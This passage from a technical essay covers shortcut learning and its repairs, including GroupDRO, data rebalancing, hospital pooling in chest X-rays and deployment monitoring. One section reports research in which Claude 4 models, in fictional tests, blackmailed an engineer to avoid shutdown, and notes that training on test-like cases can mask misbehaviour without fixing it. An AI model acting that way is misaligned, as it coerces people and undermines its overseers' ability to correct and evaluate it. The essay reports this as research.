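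This repair works because somebody recorded the marker, the marker did not match the label in some images, and the images contained no other shortcut. Real datasets seldom meet all three conditions.

### One known cue

The waterbird photographs that researchers use to test such repairs come from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who pasted birds onto new backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The same paper made GroupDRO a standard remedy. GroupDRO sorts the examples into groups by label and cue, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

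minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

This changes the learning procedure, but like rebalancing, and unlike a new loss or a generative classifier, it requires knowing the group of every training example.

GroupDRO alone raised worst-group accuracy on the waterbirds but had little or no effect on the other two benchmarks in the table. A large network can memorise all its training examples, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves GroupDRO little to reduce. GroupDRO did better on all three benchmarks when the researchers also stopped training early, before the network fitted the data perfectly. In the third benchmark, MultiNLI, which uses the same sentence-pair task as the UNMASK tests, words such as "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradicts".

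| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| GroupDRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Standard training, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| GroupDRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Stopping early without GroupDRO made the two image models much worse, so early stopping helped them only when combined with GroupDRO. The combination lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points compared with standard training that also stopped early.

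A cruder method, discarding examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, does almost as well as GroupDRO. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. On the waterbirds it left 224 pictures (four groups of 56), less than 5% of the data, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, against 87.1% for GroupDRO. Averaged across four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% for discarding, 80.5% for GroupDRO and 73.5% for standard training. GroupDRO's lead came from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and discarding scored 68.9%.

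The 73.5% for standard training is surprisingly high. On the waterbirds, standard training reached 85.5%, far above the 60.0% in the earlier paper. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data set aside for choosing between models. This required knowing the cue for every validation example. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. Discarding fell to 68.4%, below what standard training achieved when the model was chosen by worst-group accuracy. Knowing the cue therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training one, and a developer with no record of the cue can't use it for either.

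Methods that use such records have nearly solved the waterbird benchmark. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% for GroupDRO and 92.3% for DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a trained network on balanced data. DFR's success suggests that the standard network had already learned to recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight. Researchers still compete on the same datasets, though, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) classifies methods by whether they need cue records for the training data, the validation data or both.

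All of these methods need exceptions. If every waterbird in the training data is on water, there is nothing to rebalance, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that methods built on exceptions then fail. It proposes giving the birds new backgrounds instead. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a way to make the features of a pretrained image-and-text model insensitive to the background. Worst-group accuracy with this method stayed above 90% even when background and bird matched in every training picture. Neither method needs labelled exceptions, but both require knowing in advance that the background is the problem.

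### Two cues at once

Most shortcut benchmarks contain one planted shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, which contains two. The task is to classify the car in a picture as a city car, such as a hatchback, or a country car, such as a truck. Each picture also has an urban or rural background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25%.

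The researchers then discarded pictures to rebalance the training data for one cue or for both. The table gives the resulting accuracies, calculated from the gaps the researchers report.

| Training data | Usual mix | Only the object misleads | Only the background misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 86.4% | 82.3% | 28.4% |
| Rebalanced for background | 92.6% | 56.2% | 93.9% | 56.8% |
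| Rebalanced for object | 93.1% | 95.6% | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| Rebalanced for both | 71.1% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

Rebalancing the training data for one cue removed the model's weakness to that cue but made it more vulnerable to the other. Li and colleagues conclude that correcting one shortcut increases reliance on the others, which they compare to the fairground game whac-a-mole.

The table supports that only in part. When only the object misleads, the original model still has a helpful background. Without that background, accuracy will fall even if the model relies on the object exactly as much as before. The 56% in the second row is about halfway between the original model's 86% and 28%, which is consistent with this simpler explanation. The third row is harder to explain this way, because with only the background misleading, the model was right on 33% of pictures, hardly more than the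 original when both cues misled it. It probably did come to rely more on the background, although it may also have become worse at recognising cars because it had fewer pictures to learn from. The distinction matters little to someone using the model, since either way the repaired model fails on pictures that the original handled.

Rebalancing for both cues made the accuracies nearly equal but low, because so little data was left. If 5% of pictures go against a cue, discarding pictures to balance that cue leaves 10% of the data. Balancing two such cues leaves 1%, and three would leave 0.1%. GroupDRO keeps all the pictures, and with records of both cues it scored 91.6% on the usual mix and 75.2% when both cues were misleading.

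Methods that guess which examples are exceptions, without a record of any cue, reduced reliance on one shortcut at a time. Just Train Twice treats the mistakes of a briefly trained first model as likely exceptions. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, a standard network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced pictures and the object in 60.6%, so its mistakes mostly followed the background. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice accordingly reduced the loss from a misleading background from 15.3 to 8.1 points when the first model had one pass, and the loss from a misleading object from 11.2 to 5.3 points when it had two. In both cases, the loss from the other cue grew.

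The researchers' own method did much better, losing only 5.9 points when both cues were misleading. It swaps backgrounds and objects between pictures and trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration. It doesn't need a record for each picture, but someone has to list the kinds of shortcut first. Li and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that no method can remove shortcuts without an assumption of this kind.

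### A second hospital can bring a second cue

If nobody can list the shortcuts, the obvious alternative is to collect data from more places, hoping that accidental cues will cancel out. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this on four large public collections of chest X-rays, of 100,000 to 243,000 images each. They trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks on both hospitals. This favours the second network, which has seen data from both. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital and took the worst of the four figures. Adding the second hospital lowered that figure in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses, or 43%. When they held the number of training images constant, adding the second hospital lowered it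 in 51%.

Their explanation is that combining two collections can create a correlation that neither had, as in Zech's pooled data. In the Boston collection, 6.8% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in the NIH collection, so about 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined data come from Boston, but only 67% of the images without that label do. The hospital is also easy to identify, since a network could tell some pairs of hospitals apart with 99.6% accuracy from the central 8 by 8 pixels of an image.

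A network that used this cue would improve on sick patients from the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients from the other, and get worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues found that pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. But some of the loss may have another cause. The worst group often did very badly anyway (the median for pneumonia was 16%), which suggests that the models missed most sick patients. Adding a hospital where the disease is rarer would make a model less likely to diagnose it at any hospital, with or without a shortcut. For most diseases, the harm was greatest when the added hospital had the lower rate.

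In the 47 cases where adding data from the second hospital had hurt performance, balancing the disease rates between the two hospitals improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45, but it beat training on one hospital alone in only 33. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded images. Even in theory, balancing may not remove the shortcut. It stops the hospital from predicting disease by itself, but the hospital can still help predict disease in combination with the rest of the image.

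Training on more than one hospital still often helps. Adding the second one improved results in more than half the cases, and Zech's pooled pneumonia model did slightly better at a third hospital than models trained on one. Suleman and colleagues' review of radiology models also found that performance on outside data improved with training on several centres and with adding artificial images made by a generative network, which raised one model's external AUROC from 0.836 to 0.933. In the fake-speech experiments, extra data made one detector less sensitive to silence and another more sensitive. Whether each source supplies a similar mix of labels matters more than the number of sources, and a developer can check the mix before training.

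### Corrections that worked only at home

A remedy for shortcuts can succeed on every test at the hospital where a model was developed and still not work at other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied models that might use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using several remedies, including resampling, GroupDRO and DANN, which here removes demographic information from a model's features. They measured how much more often each model missed disease in one group of patients than in another.

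On data from the same source as their training data, standard models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients under 40 and patients over 80. The training methods GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap with almost no loss of AUROC.

The researchers next tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere. Fairness was less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. So for half the combinations, a smaller gap at the development hospital gave little or no indication that the gap would be smaller at a new one.

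That does not prove that the old shortcut survived the repair. Moving a model to a new hospital can also raise its error rate more for some groups of patients than for others. One model trained on Stanford X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate. In Boston, the error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap that was not visible in the training data. Correcting a link between sex and diagnosis in the Stanford images could not have prevented this if the cause was, for example, a difference in how the two hospitals position patients.

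Yang and colleagues found a better way to choose a model before deployment. The models whose features encoded the least about a patient's age, sex or race had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals, on average, than the models that had looked fairest at the original hospital. Among these networks, those that encoded more also tended to have larger gaps, although a model can encode an attribute without using it. Choosing a model this way requires no data from the new hospital, but it does require a record of each patient's attributes at the original one.

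### Data from everywhere

Collecting data from much of the internet, rather than from two hospitals, doesn't guarantee enough exceptions to every accidental cue. The Whac-A-Mole researchers found such a cue in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because carton factories had put their names on pictures they posted online. When the researchers added a similar watermark to the test pictures, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it labelled pictures without cartons as cartons.

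Models pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures lost far less, often between 3 and 5 points. The extra data may not explain this, because a very large network trained on ImageNet alone lost only 3.5. The wider data also still contained the cue. A version of CLIP, an image-and-text model, trained on two billion web pictures was 16 points better at recognising cartons when the watermark was present, and Li and colleagues found the same kind of watermark on carton pictures in its training data. Collecting more web pictures adds more from the people whose habits created the link. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) argues that larger image-and-text models do not solve the problem either, and uses UrbanCars as its harder test.

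Language models train on still broader data, and they can pick up shortcuts that few readers would think to look for. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied grammatical patterns. If questions about countries usually have the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?", a model might learn to answer with a country whenever that sequence appears, whatever the words mean.

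To test this, they took OLMo-2, an open model already trained on about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained it further on 21,606 examples. Each kind of fact in these examples, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. They then changed the wording but kept the pattern, or borrowed a pattern from another subject. The table shows how often the largest version, with 13 billion parameters, gave the original answer.

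| Wording | Usual pattern for the subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The third row is the most telling, because replacing words with their opposites changed what the sentence meant but hardly ever changed the answer. The borrowed pattern kept the facts the same but more than halved the score. Scores fell by similar amounts in the versions with one and seven billion parameters, so the larger size gave no protection. But grammar alone was not enough. The paper opens with a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", yet when random words were put into the usual pattern, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the original answer only 13% of the time.

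Shaib and colleagues had planted this shortcut. Their experiment shows that a model can still learn a new shortcut from a small, uniform dataset after very broad training. This matters in practice because developers commonly finish training a language model on much smaller sets of instructions, many of them written to a template.

It is less clear whether models in use have learned such shortcuts on their own. Shaib and colleagues tested several on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of templated instructions. In judging the mood of short messages, OLMo-2 with seven billion parameters scored 85% on familiar patterns and 48% on unfamiliar ones, with synonyms used in both. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. But the researchers could not observe which patterns were familiar to a model, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly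 with its original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model would therefore also do worse on the unfamiliar set if those phrasings were harder for it for some other reason. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so these figures are a poor guide to the newest systems.

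### A parallel in alignment training

Anthropic met a similar problem when it tried to train misbehaviour out of its Claude models. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

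Improving the answers in the training transcripts helped more than using scenarios that resembled the test. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the misbehaviour rate on the test fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. However, training on test-like cases brought no comparable improvement on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes the test less able to detect misbehaviour without making the model much safer.

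The researchers then used examples quite different from the test, in which a person asks the AI for advice on an ethical problem, so the AI has no harmful action to take. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model did best on the audit. This depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

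The results resemble shortcut learning in that a model improved on the cases it had trained on and on a similar test, but changed little on a different kind of test. They don't establish that the model learned a shortcut, because Kutasov and colleagues did not identify a cue it was using in place of good judgment, and a model that had merely learned good behaviour for one type of situation would give the same results. The researchers trace the original fault to a gap in coverage. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test gave the model tools and let it act. Adding descriptions of tools to those conversations improved the test results, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

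Developers can curate data for broader coverage without a list of cues, but they need some idea of what the model should learn, and a finite set of examples may not settle that. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had trained on earlier.

### What developers have to know first

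Curation is most reliable when someone can identify the cue and the data either contain exceptions to it or can be edited to create them. DeGrave's first COVID-19 dataset took its positives and negatives from separate sources, so it had no exceptions and rebalancing would have left no data. Swapping backgrounds can create exceptions for birds because a bird is easy to cut out of a picture. Noise that a scanner spreads over a whole X-ray is much harder to separate from the patient.

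Even with a complete record of every cue, developers would still have to decide which ones to neutralise. Yang and colleagues note that sex affects the risk of breast cancer, and that a model for such a disease should rely on sex as much as its true effect warrants. The correlation between a cue and a diagnosis does not show whether a model should rely on that cue. In the invented hospital, the lung sign and the marker both predict pneumonia, and a developer who balanced the data to remove both correlations would leave the model with no usable cue.

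## Does monitoring catch a shortcut failure in time?

Data curation deals with cues that people already know about. For the rest, people who blame the change in deployment recommend monitoring the model after release. A hospital can monitor the inputs (the images that arrive), the outputs (the model's answers and stated confidence) or the results (how often the answers match confirmed diagnoses). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

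They also separate two questions that a hospital can easily confuse. One is whether the data have changed at all. The other is whether the model's performance M has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that the hospital chose in advance:

M(before) − M(after) > τ

A hospital can often answer the first question from unlabelled images. To answer the second, it needs labels that show which answers were right, and these often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive.

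### What each monitor shows at the second hospital

Suppose the model from the invented hospital relies only on the marker, so its confidence is 95% for every answer. The table includes this model at the second hospital, where staff send patients to whichever machine is free, and at a third hospital, which keeps the first one's routine but has a scanner so blurry that the lung sign agrees with the diagnosis only half the time.

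| What the hospital measures | First hospital | Second, random machines | Third, blurry scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker points to pneumonia | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Positive answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Marker and lung sign agree | 81.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% | 95% |

At the second hospital, accuracy falls by 45 points while the first three measurements do not change. Half the images still have the marker, but it no longer indicates which patients have pneumonia.

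This is a worst case, because the two hospitals use the marked machine equally often. If that machine took only 30% of the second hospital's images, the share of positive answers would fall from 50% to 30%, and a sample of 50 images would usually show the change.

The agreement between marker and lung sign does change. An alarm set at 17 or more disagreements in 50 images would catch the fall 99% of the time and go off falsely in fewer than 1% of batches. But someone has to read the lung sign separately on every image, and a hospital that suspected the marker enough to do that could test the model directly. The alarm would also go off at the third hospital, where the model works as well as before.

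Confirmed results are far more informative. With an alarm at four or more errors in ten confirmed cases, the hospital would catch the fall to 50% accuracy 83% of the time, and a model that is still 95% accurate would trigger a false alarm in about one batch in a thousand. With 20 cases and an alarm at five or more errors, the detection rate is 99% and the false alarm rate is about 0.3%.

The obstacle is therefore the delay in getting labels, not the number needed. If the hospital takes 100 X-rays a day, it sees the first ten patients within hours. But if confirming a diagnosis takes two weeks, the model will have processed 1,400 images before the first confirmation arrives and got about 700 wrong, compared with 70 at its old error rate.

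Substitute labels would arrive sooner. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review, describes using the answers of a reference model, or of the monitored model itself, as labels, but warns that this can spread their bias. If the marker-based model supplied its own labels, it would score perfectly even when it was wrong, and a second model trained at the first hospital might have learned the same shortcut.

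### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

At both the second and third hospitals, each of the four combinations of marker and lung sign makes up a quarter of the images, and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. Yet it is right on half the images at one hospital and 95% at the other. No formula that uses only these unlabelled records can give the correct accuracy for both.

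*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, labelled development data and unlabelled deployment inputs determine its accuracy in deployment only if they also determine Q(Y | X), the label's dependence on the input there. If the shift can be arbitrary, they don't determine Q(Y | X). Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't help, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026). A larger sample describes the inputs more exactly, but it cannot show which of the possible relationships between input and label holds unless some assumption connects development to deployment.

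People often have such assumptions. For example, an engineer who saw the blur in the third hospital's images might guess that the lung sign had failed rather than the marker. That guess depends on knowing what blur does to a picture, and the hospital's records of the two cues do not contain that information.

The usual assumption in software is covariate shift, which leaves Q(Y | X) unchanged. This assumption allows importance weighting, which gives more weight to development examples that resemble the new data. At the first hospital, the marker was right on 99% of images where the two cues agreed and on 77% where they disagreed. Weighting these groups equally, to match the new mix, gives an estimated accuracy of 88%. This estimate is 38 points too high for the second hospital and 7 points too low for the third.

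Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data* proposes one called average thresholded confidence. The developer uses labelled development data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy. In deployment, the share of new examples above the same threshold is the accuracy estimate. The method did better than earlier ones on many image benchmarks but made large errors when the new data contained unfamiliar subpopulations. The paper also analyses an artificial task with a spurious feature, where the guarantee for the method's estimate requires a classifier that also uses the stable feature. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that uses only the marker, and since that model's confidence never varies, the estimate would be the same at all three hospitals.

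A model that reads both cues but always gives the marker's answer would provide some warning, because it is less confident when the cues disagree. Its average confidence would fall from 95% to 88% at the second hospital. Staff could notice the change but would badly underestimate the damage.

### Warnings from disagreement and confidence

Another approach is to compare models that all fit the development data. If they disagree on new inputs, at least one must be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, build these comparisons into one network. Its last layer represents a range of possible weights, so they can draw many slightly different versions without retraining. They take batches of familiar data and measure how far the main model differs from the version that disagrees with it most. They then raise an alarm if the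 figure for a new batch is higher than for 90% of the familiar ones.

The table shows how often the method raised an alarm on three datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new data.

| Cases in the batch | Heart disease records, new hospitals | Everyday photographs, new collection | Tissue slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |

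The slide results are good, but the heart record results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points even at 50 cases. A false alarm rate of up to 10% is also about a hundred times that of the ten-case alarm with true labels, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. The method's formal guarantees hold only under assumptions about the shift.

The method's main attraction is that it can ignore harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tracked its performance over later half-year periods. Performance hardly fell, and the method raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older ones, performance clearly fell, and the method detected the drop.

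Disagreement between versions of the model would help detect reliance on the marker only if some versions gave more weight to the lung sign. Those versions would then disagree with the main model more often at the second hospital. But the versions share all their layers except the last, so if the earlier layers have discarded the lung sign, every version will rely on the marker and they will agree.

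Rules about which answers are plausible can catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote such rules as small programs. One flags an object in a video when its predicted class changes rapidly. A hospital could apply the same idea to patients who have two X-rays on the same day. If staff choose the machine independently for each X-ray, the marker-based model would give conflicting diagnoses for 9.5% of these pairs at the first hospital and 50% at the second, but only 9.5% at the hospital with the blurry scanner. This check distinguishes the second hospital from the one with the blurry scanner without any labels, because it adds the assumption that a patient's diagnosis doesn't change between the two images. However, few patients have two X-rays in a day, so the evidence would build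 up slowly.

Hospitals also hope that doctors will spot individual errors from the explanation map beside each answer. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. They moved the networks to Stanford and to two hospitals in Hanoi, and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to a network's confidence never raised the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by more than 0.011. For one network, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

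Confidence alone distinguished correct positive answers from false ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, 57% of one network's positive answers were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. The maps also differed between hospitals, so a monitor could use them to detect a move to another hospital, but the direction of the change didn't show whether the answers had become less reliable.

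### Identifying the kind of change

When a hospital detects a change, the right response depends on the cause. Adjusting the model's outputs may be enough if a disease has become more common, but the same adjustment can make the predicted probabilities worse if a new scanner has changed the images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for telling these cases apart without labels from the new site.

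1. It compares the model's outputs on the new images with its outputs on a labelled reference set. It also compares the images themselves, using features from a separate network that learned to describe pictures without any labels.
2. If either comparison shows a difference, it estimates how common the disease is among the new images.
3. It resamples the reference set to match that estimate and compares the features again.
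4. If the difference has gone, the method attributes the shift to prevalence, meaning how common the disease is. If it remains, the images have changed, and a further comparison of outputs shows whether prevalence has changed as well.

The method needs to compare both outputs and features because each comparison detects different changes. Comparing outputs was better for detecting changes in prevalence, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 exams, it detected only 25% of changes in the mix of mammography scanners, while comparing features detected at least 80%. A hospital that monitors only its model's outputs could therefore miss most changes of equipment.

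In the 2025 version, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, the method correctly identified the kind of shift in 91% of trials for changes in prevalence and 87% for changes in the images, typically with 500 new images. When prevalence and the share of women changed together, it was correct 75% of the time.

These rates apply to shifts the researchers created by changing the proportions of patients, scanners or diagnoses. Roschewitz and colleagues assume that the other relationships stay the same, and their method has no category for a changed link between a cue and the disease. At the second invented hospital, prevalence is still 50%. The method might detect from the features that the marker and lung sign now agree less often, but it would report this as a change in the images, as it would for the blurry scanner. Staff might then try to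 make the new images resemble the old ones, which would not restore the marker's link to pneumonia.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) is more pessimistic, calling types of shift "generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data". Both positions are reasonable, because identification works when the true cause is on a short list and each cause leaves a different trace, but becomes unreliable when a cause is missing from the list.

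### Reproducing the change on old data

Engineers who know how conditions have changed can simulate the change on old labeled examples. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. Its main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded listening might fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database error has replaced some people's activity with zeros, which doesn't affect their plans.

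A method that assumes the wrong cause can do worse than no method. The researchers estimated the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers it finds with the share of its warnings that are right. When the database had failed, importance weighting was off by 0.16, while assuming that performance hadn't changed was off by 0.09. When behaviour had changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01. A method that assumes people's outcomes have stayed the same was off by 0.05 when the database had failed and by 0.41 when behaviour had changed.

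Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes. If age is now missing from 60% of records, they delete it from a similar share of the old records and fill the gaps as the live system would. They then reweight the old records to match the current population, using only variables that the fault did not affect, and score the model against the known labels. Across twelve public datasets with missing-data faults, this combined method's average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. On the subscription data, the figures were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5. For one set of loans, however, assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1 than the combined method.

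The same tests can show which repair is worth making. In a simulated twelve-week run on the subscription data, one fault affected a large share of records in the sixth week, but fixing it would have gained little. A fault in how the system classified payments mattered most. In the twelfth week, restoring out-of-date activity data would have lowered F1. An alarm that reports only the size of a change would have led engineers to the wrong fault.

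In this run, true labels arrived after 37 days. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The researchers don't know what caused the fall, but it was in the original data and didn't come from the faults they had added. They also simulated every fault, and in the main experiments they assumed that engineers had identified it correctly.

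The approach gives the right answer for the marker, but only if the engineer knows that staff now assign the machines differently. The engineer could then take the first hospital's labelled images, reassign the markers at random and run the model again. Accuracy would be 50%, the same as at the second hospital, where importance weighting predicted 88%.

### The first day, a slow decline and a sudden event

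At the second hospital, the model is wrong half the time from its first day. Monitoring that used the hospital's first month as a baseline would never raise an alarm, because accuracy would start at 50% and stay there. The right check is to test the model locally before anyone relies on it, as in recurring local validation, and compare the result with the developer's figure of 95%.

Real models can fail as abruptly. Chapagai and colleagues set their networks' decision thresholds on NIH data. At Stanford, one network's detection rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to 0.8%, or about one of the 121 X-rays with edema. The network still ranked X-rays with edema above the others well (AUROC over 0.82), so a new threshold might have fixed much of the problem. A trial with local labels would have revealed the failure before it affected a patient. Such a trial can also reveal faults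 unrelated to shortcuts, such as the differently prepared data that Singh and colleagues found.

A slow decline takes more cases to detect. If the first hospital gradually changed its routine until the marker agreed with the diagnosis in 90% of cases rather than 95%, the four-error alarm would go off in only about one in 80 batches of ten. If the hospital instead added up results over 200 confirmed cases and set the alarm at 17 errors, it would catch the decline about four times in five, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. The delay matters less here because few extra errors occur while the hospital waits.

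Monitoring is most valuable during sudden events, which is also when labels are most likely to come too late. Michigan's hospital could pause its sepsis alerts without waiting for confirmed diagnoses because nurses could see that there were too many alerts. A sudden change in the marker's meaning might not produce such a visible sign.

Monitoring can prevent most of the harm even if it catches the failure late. Suppose the first hospital switches overnight to random machines. At 100 X-rays a day, the model makes 45 more errors a day than before. If the hospital stops it after two weeks, it will have made about 630 extra errors. If the hospital discovers the problem at a yearly audit, that number could exceed 16,000. Monitoring works even if nobody suspected the marker, because the alarm depends only on wrong answers. It would work equally well for a new disease, a replaced scanner or a broken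 database.

Hospitals can prepare for a shortcut failure before an alarm. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes an open platform for running imaging models in hospitals, where every model needs a label before it can reach doctors' screens. The label states the model's intended use, its performance in different groups of patients, its known failures and the date of its last check. The platform then tracks whether the model's probabilities remain accurate and whether gaps open between groups. If performance falls, staff still have to find out why. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* criticises most correction methods for applying a ready-made fix without examining the cause. Retraining on the hospital's newest images after the marker failed would probably teach the model to use the lung sign, since the marker would no longer help.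 If the hospital only adjusted the decision threshold, a model that relies only on the marker would still be right only half the time.

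## How incident records and the law assign the cause

Hospital staff can stop using a failing model without knowing why it failed, but people who keep incident records, judge compensation claims or enforce safety rules usually have to name a cause or a responsible party. A shortcut makes this difficult because the fault exists when the developer releases the model, while the harm may not appear until years later.

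### What an incident record can establish

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI systems in use. Aviation has long required incident reports with a full analysis, but AI had no such requirement in 2022. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a way to infer causes from public reports. An annotator first labels the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The annotator then uses expert knowledge and earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal to infer which methods the developers probably used and which technical causes are likely. Annotators link each label to passages in the reports and explain their reasoning.

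Two of the example labels for causes fit the invented hospital. "Distributional Bias" could describe a training set in which most pneumonia images came from one machine, and "Concept Drift" could describe a later change in how staff assign patients to machines. "Concept Drift" fits less well if the model moves to another hospital, because "drift" usually means a change over time. Neither label covers the learning procedure, but the list is open, so an annotator could add one that does.

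An incident can have several causes. The first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor labelled, about 12% of the database, averaged 3.78 causes each. An annotator can therefore record both the fault and its trigger, which fits the joint-cause view, but the labels don't show which cause was the fault, which was the trigger, or how much each mattered.

Annotators also mark each label as "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning they judge it more likely than not to be relevant. They marked 49% of the labels as known, but that figure includes labels for goals and methods, which are easier to establish than causes. If the annotators were certain of every goal, they were certain of only about 39% of the other labels. Goals and methods together made up 49% of all labels, so the total would be the same if the annotators had known every goal and method but no causes.

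Annotators who use earlier incidents as a guide, and have blamed biased data for several X-ray failures, may blame it for the next one even if a broken scanner caused it. A count of causes in such a database is better read as a summary of expert opinion than as independent evidence of how often each cause occurs.

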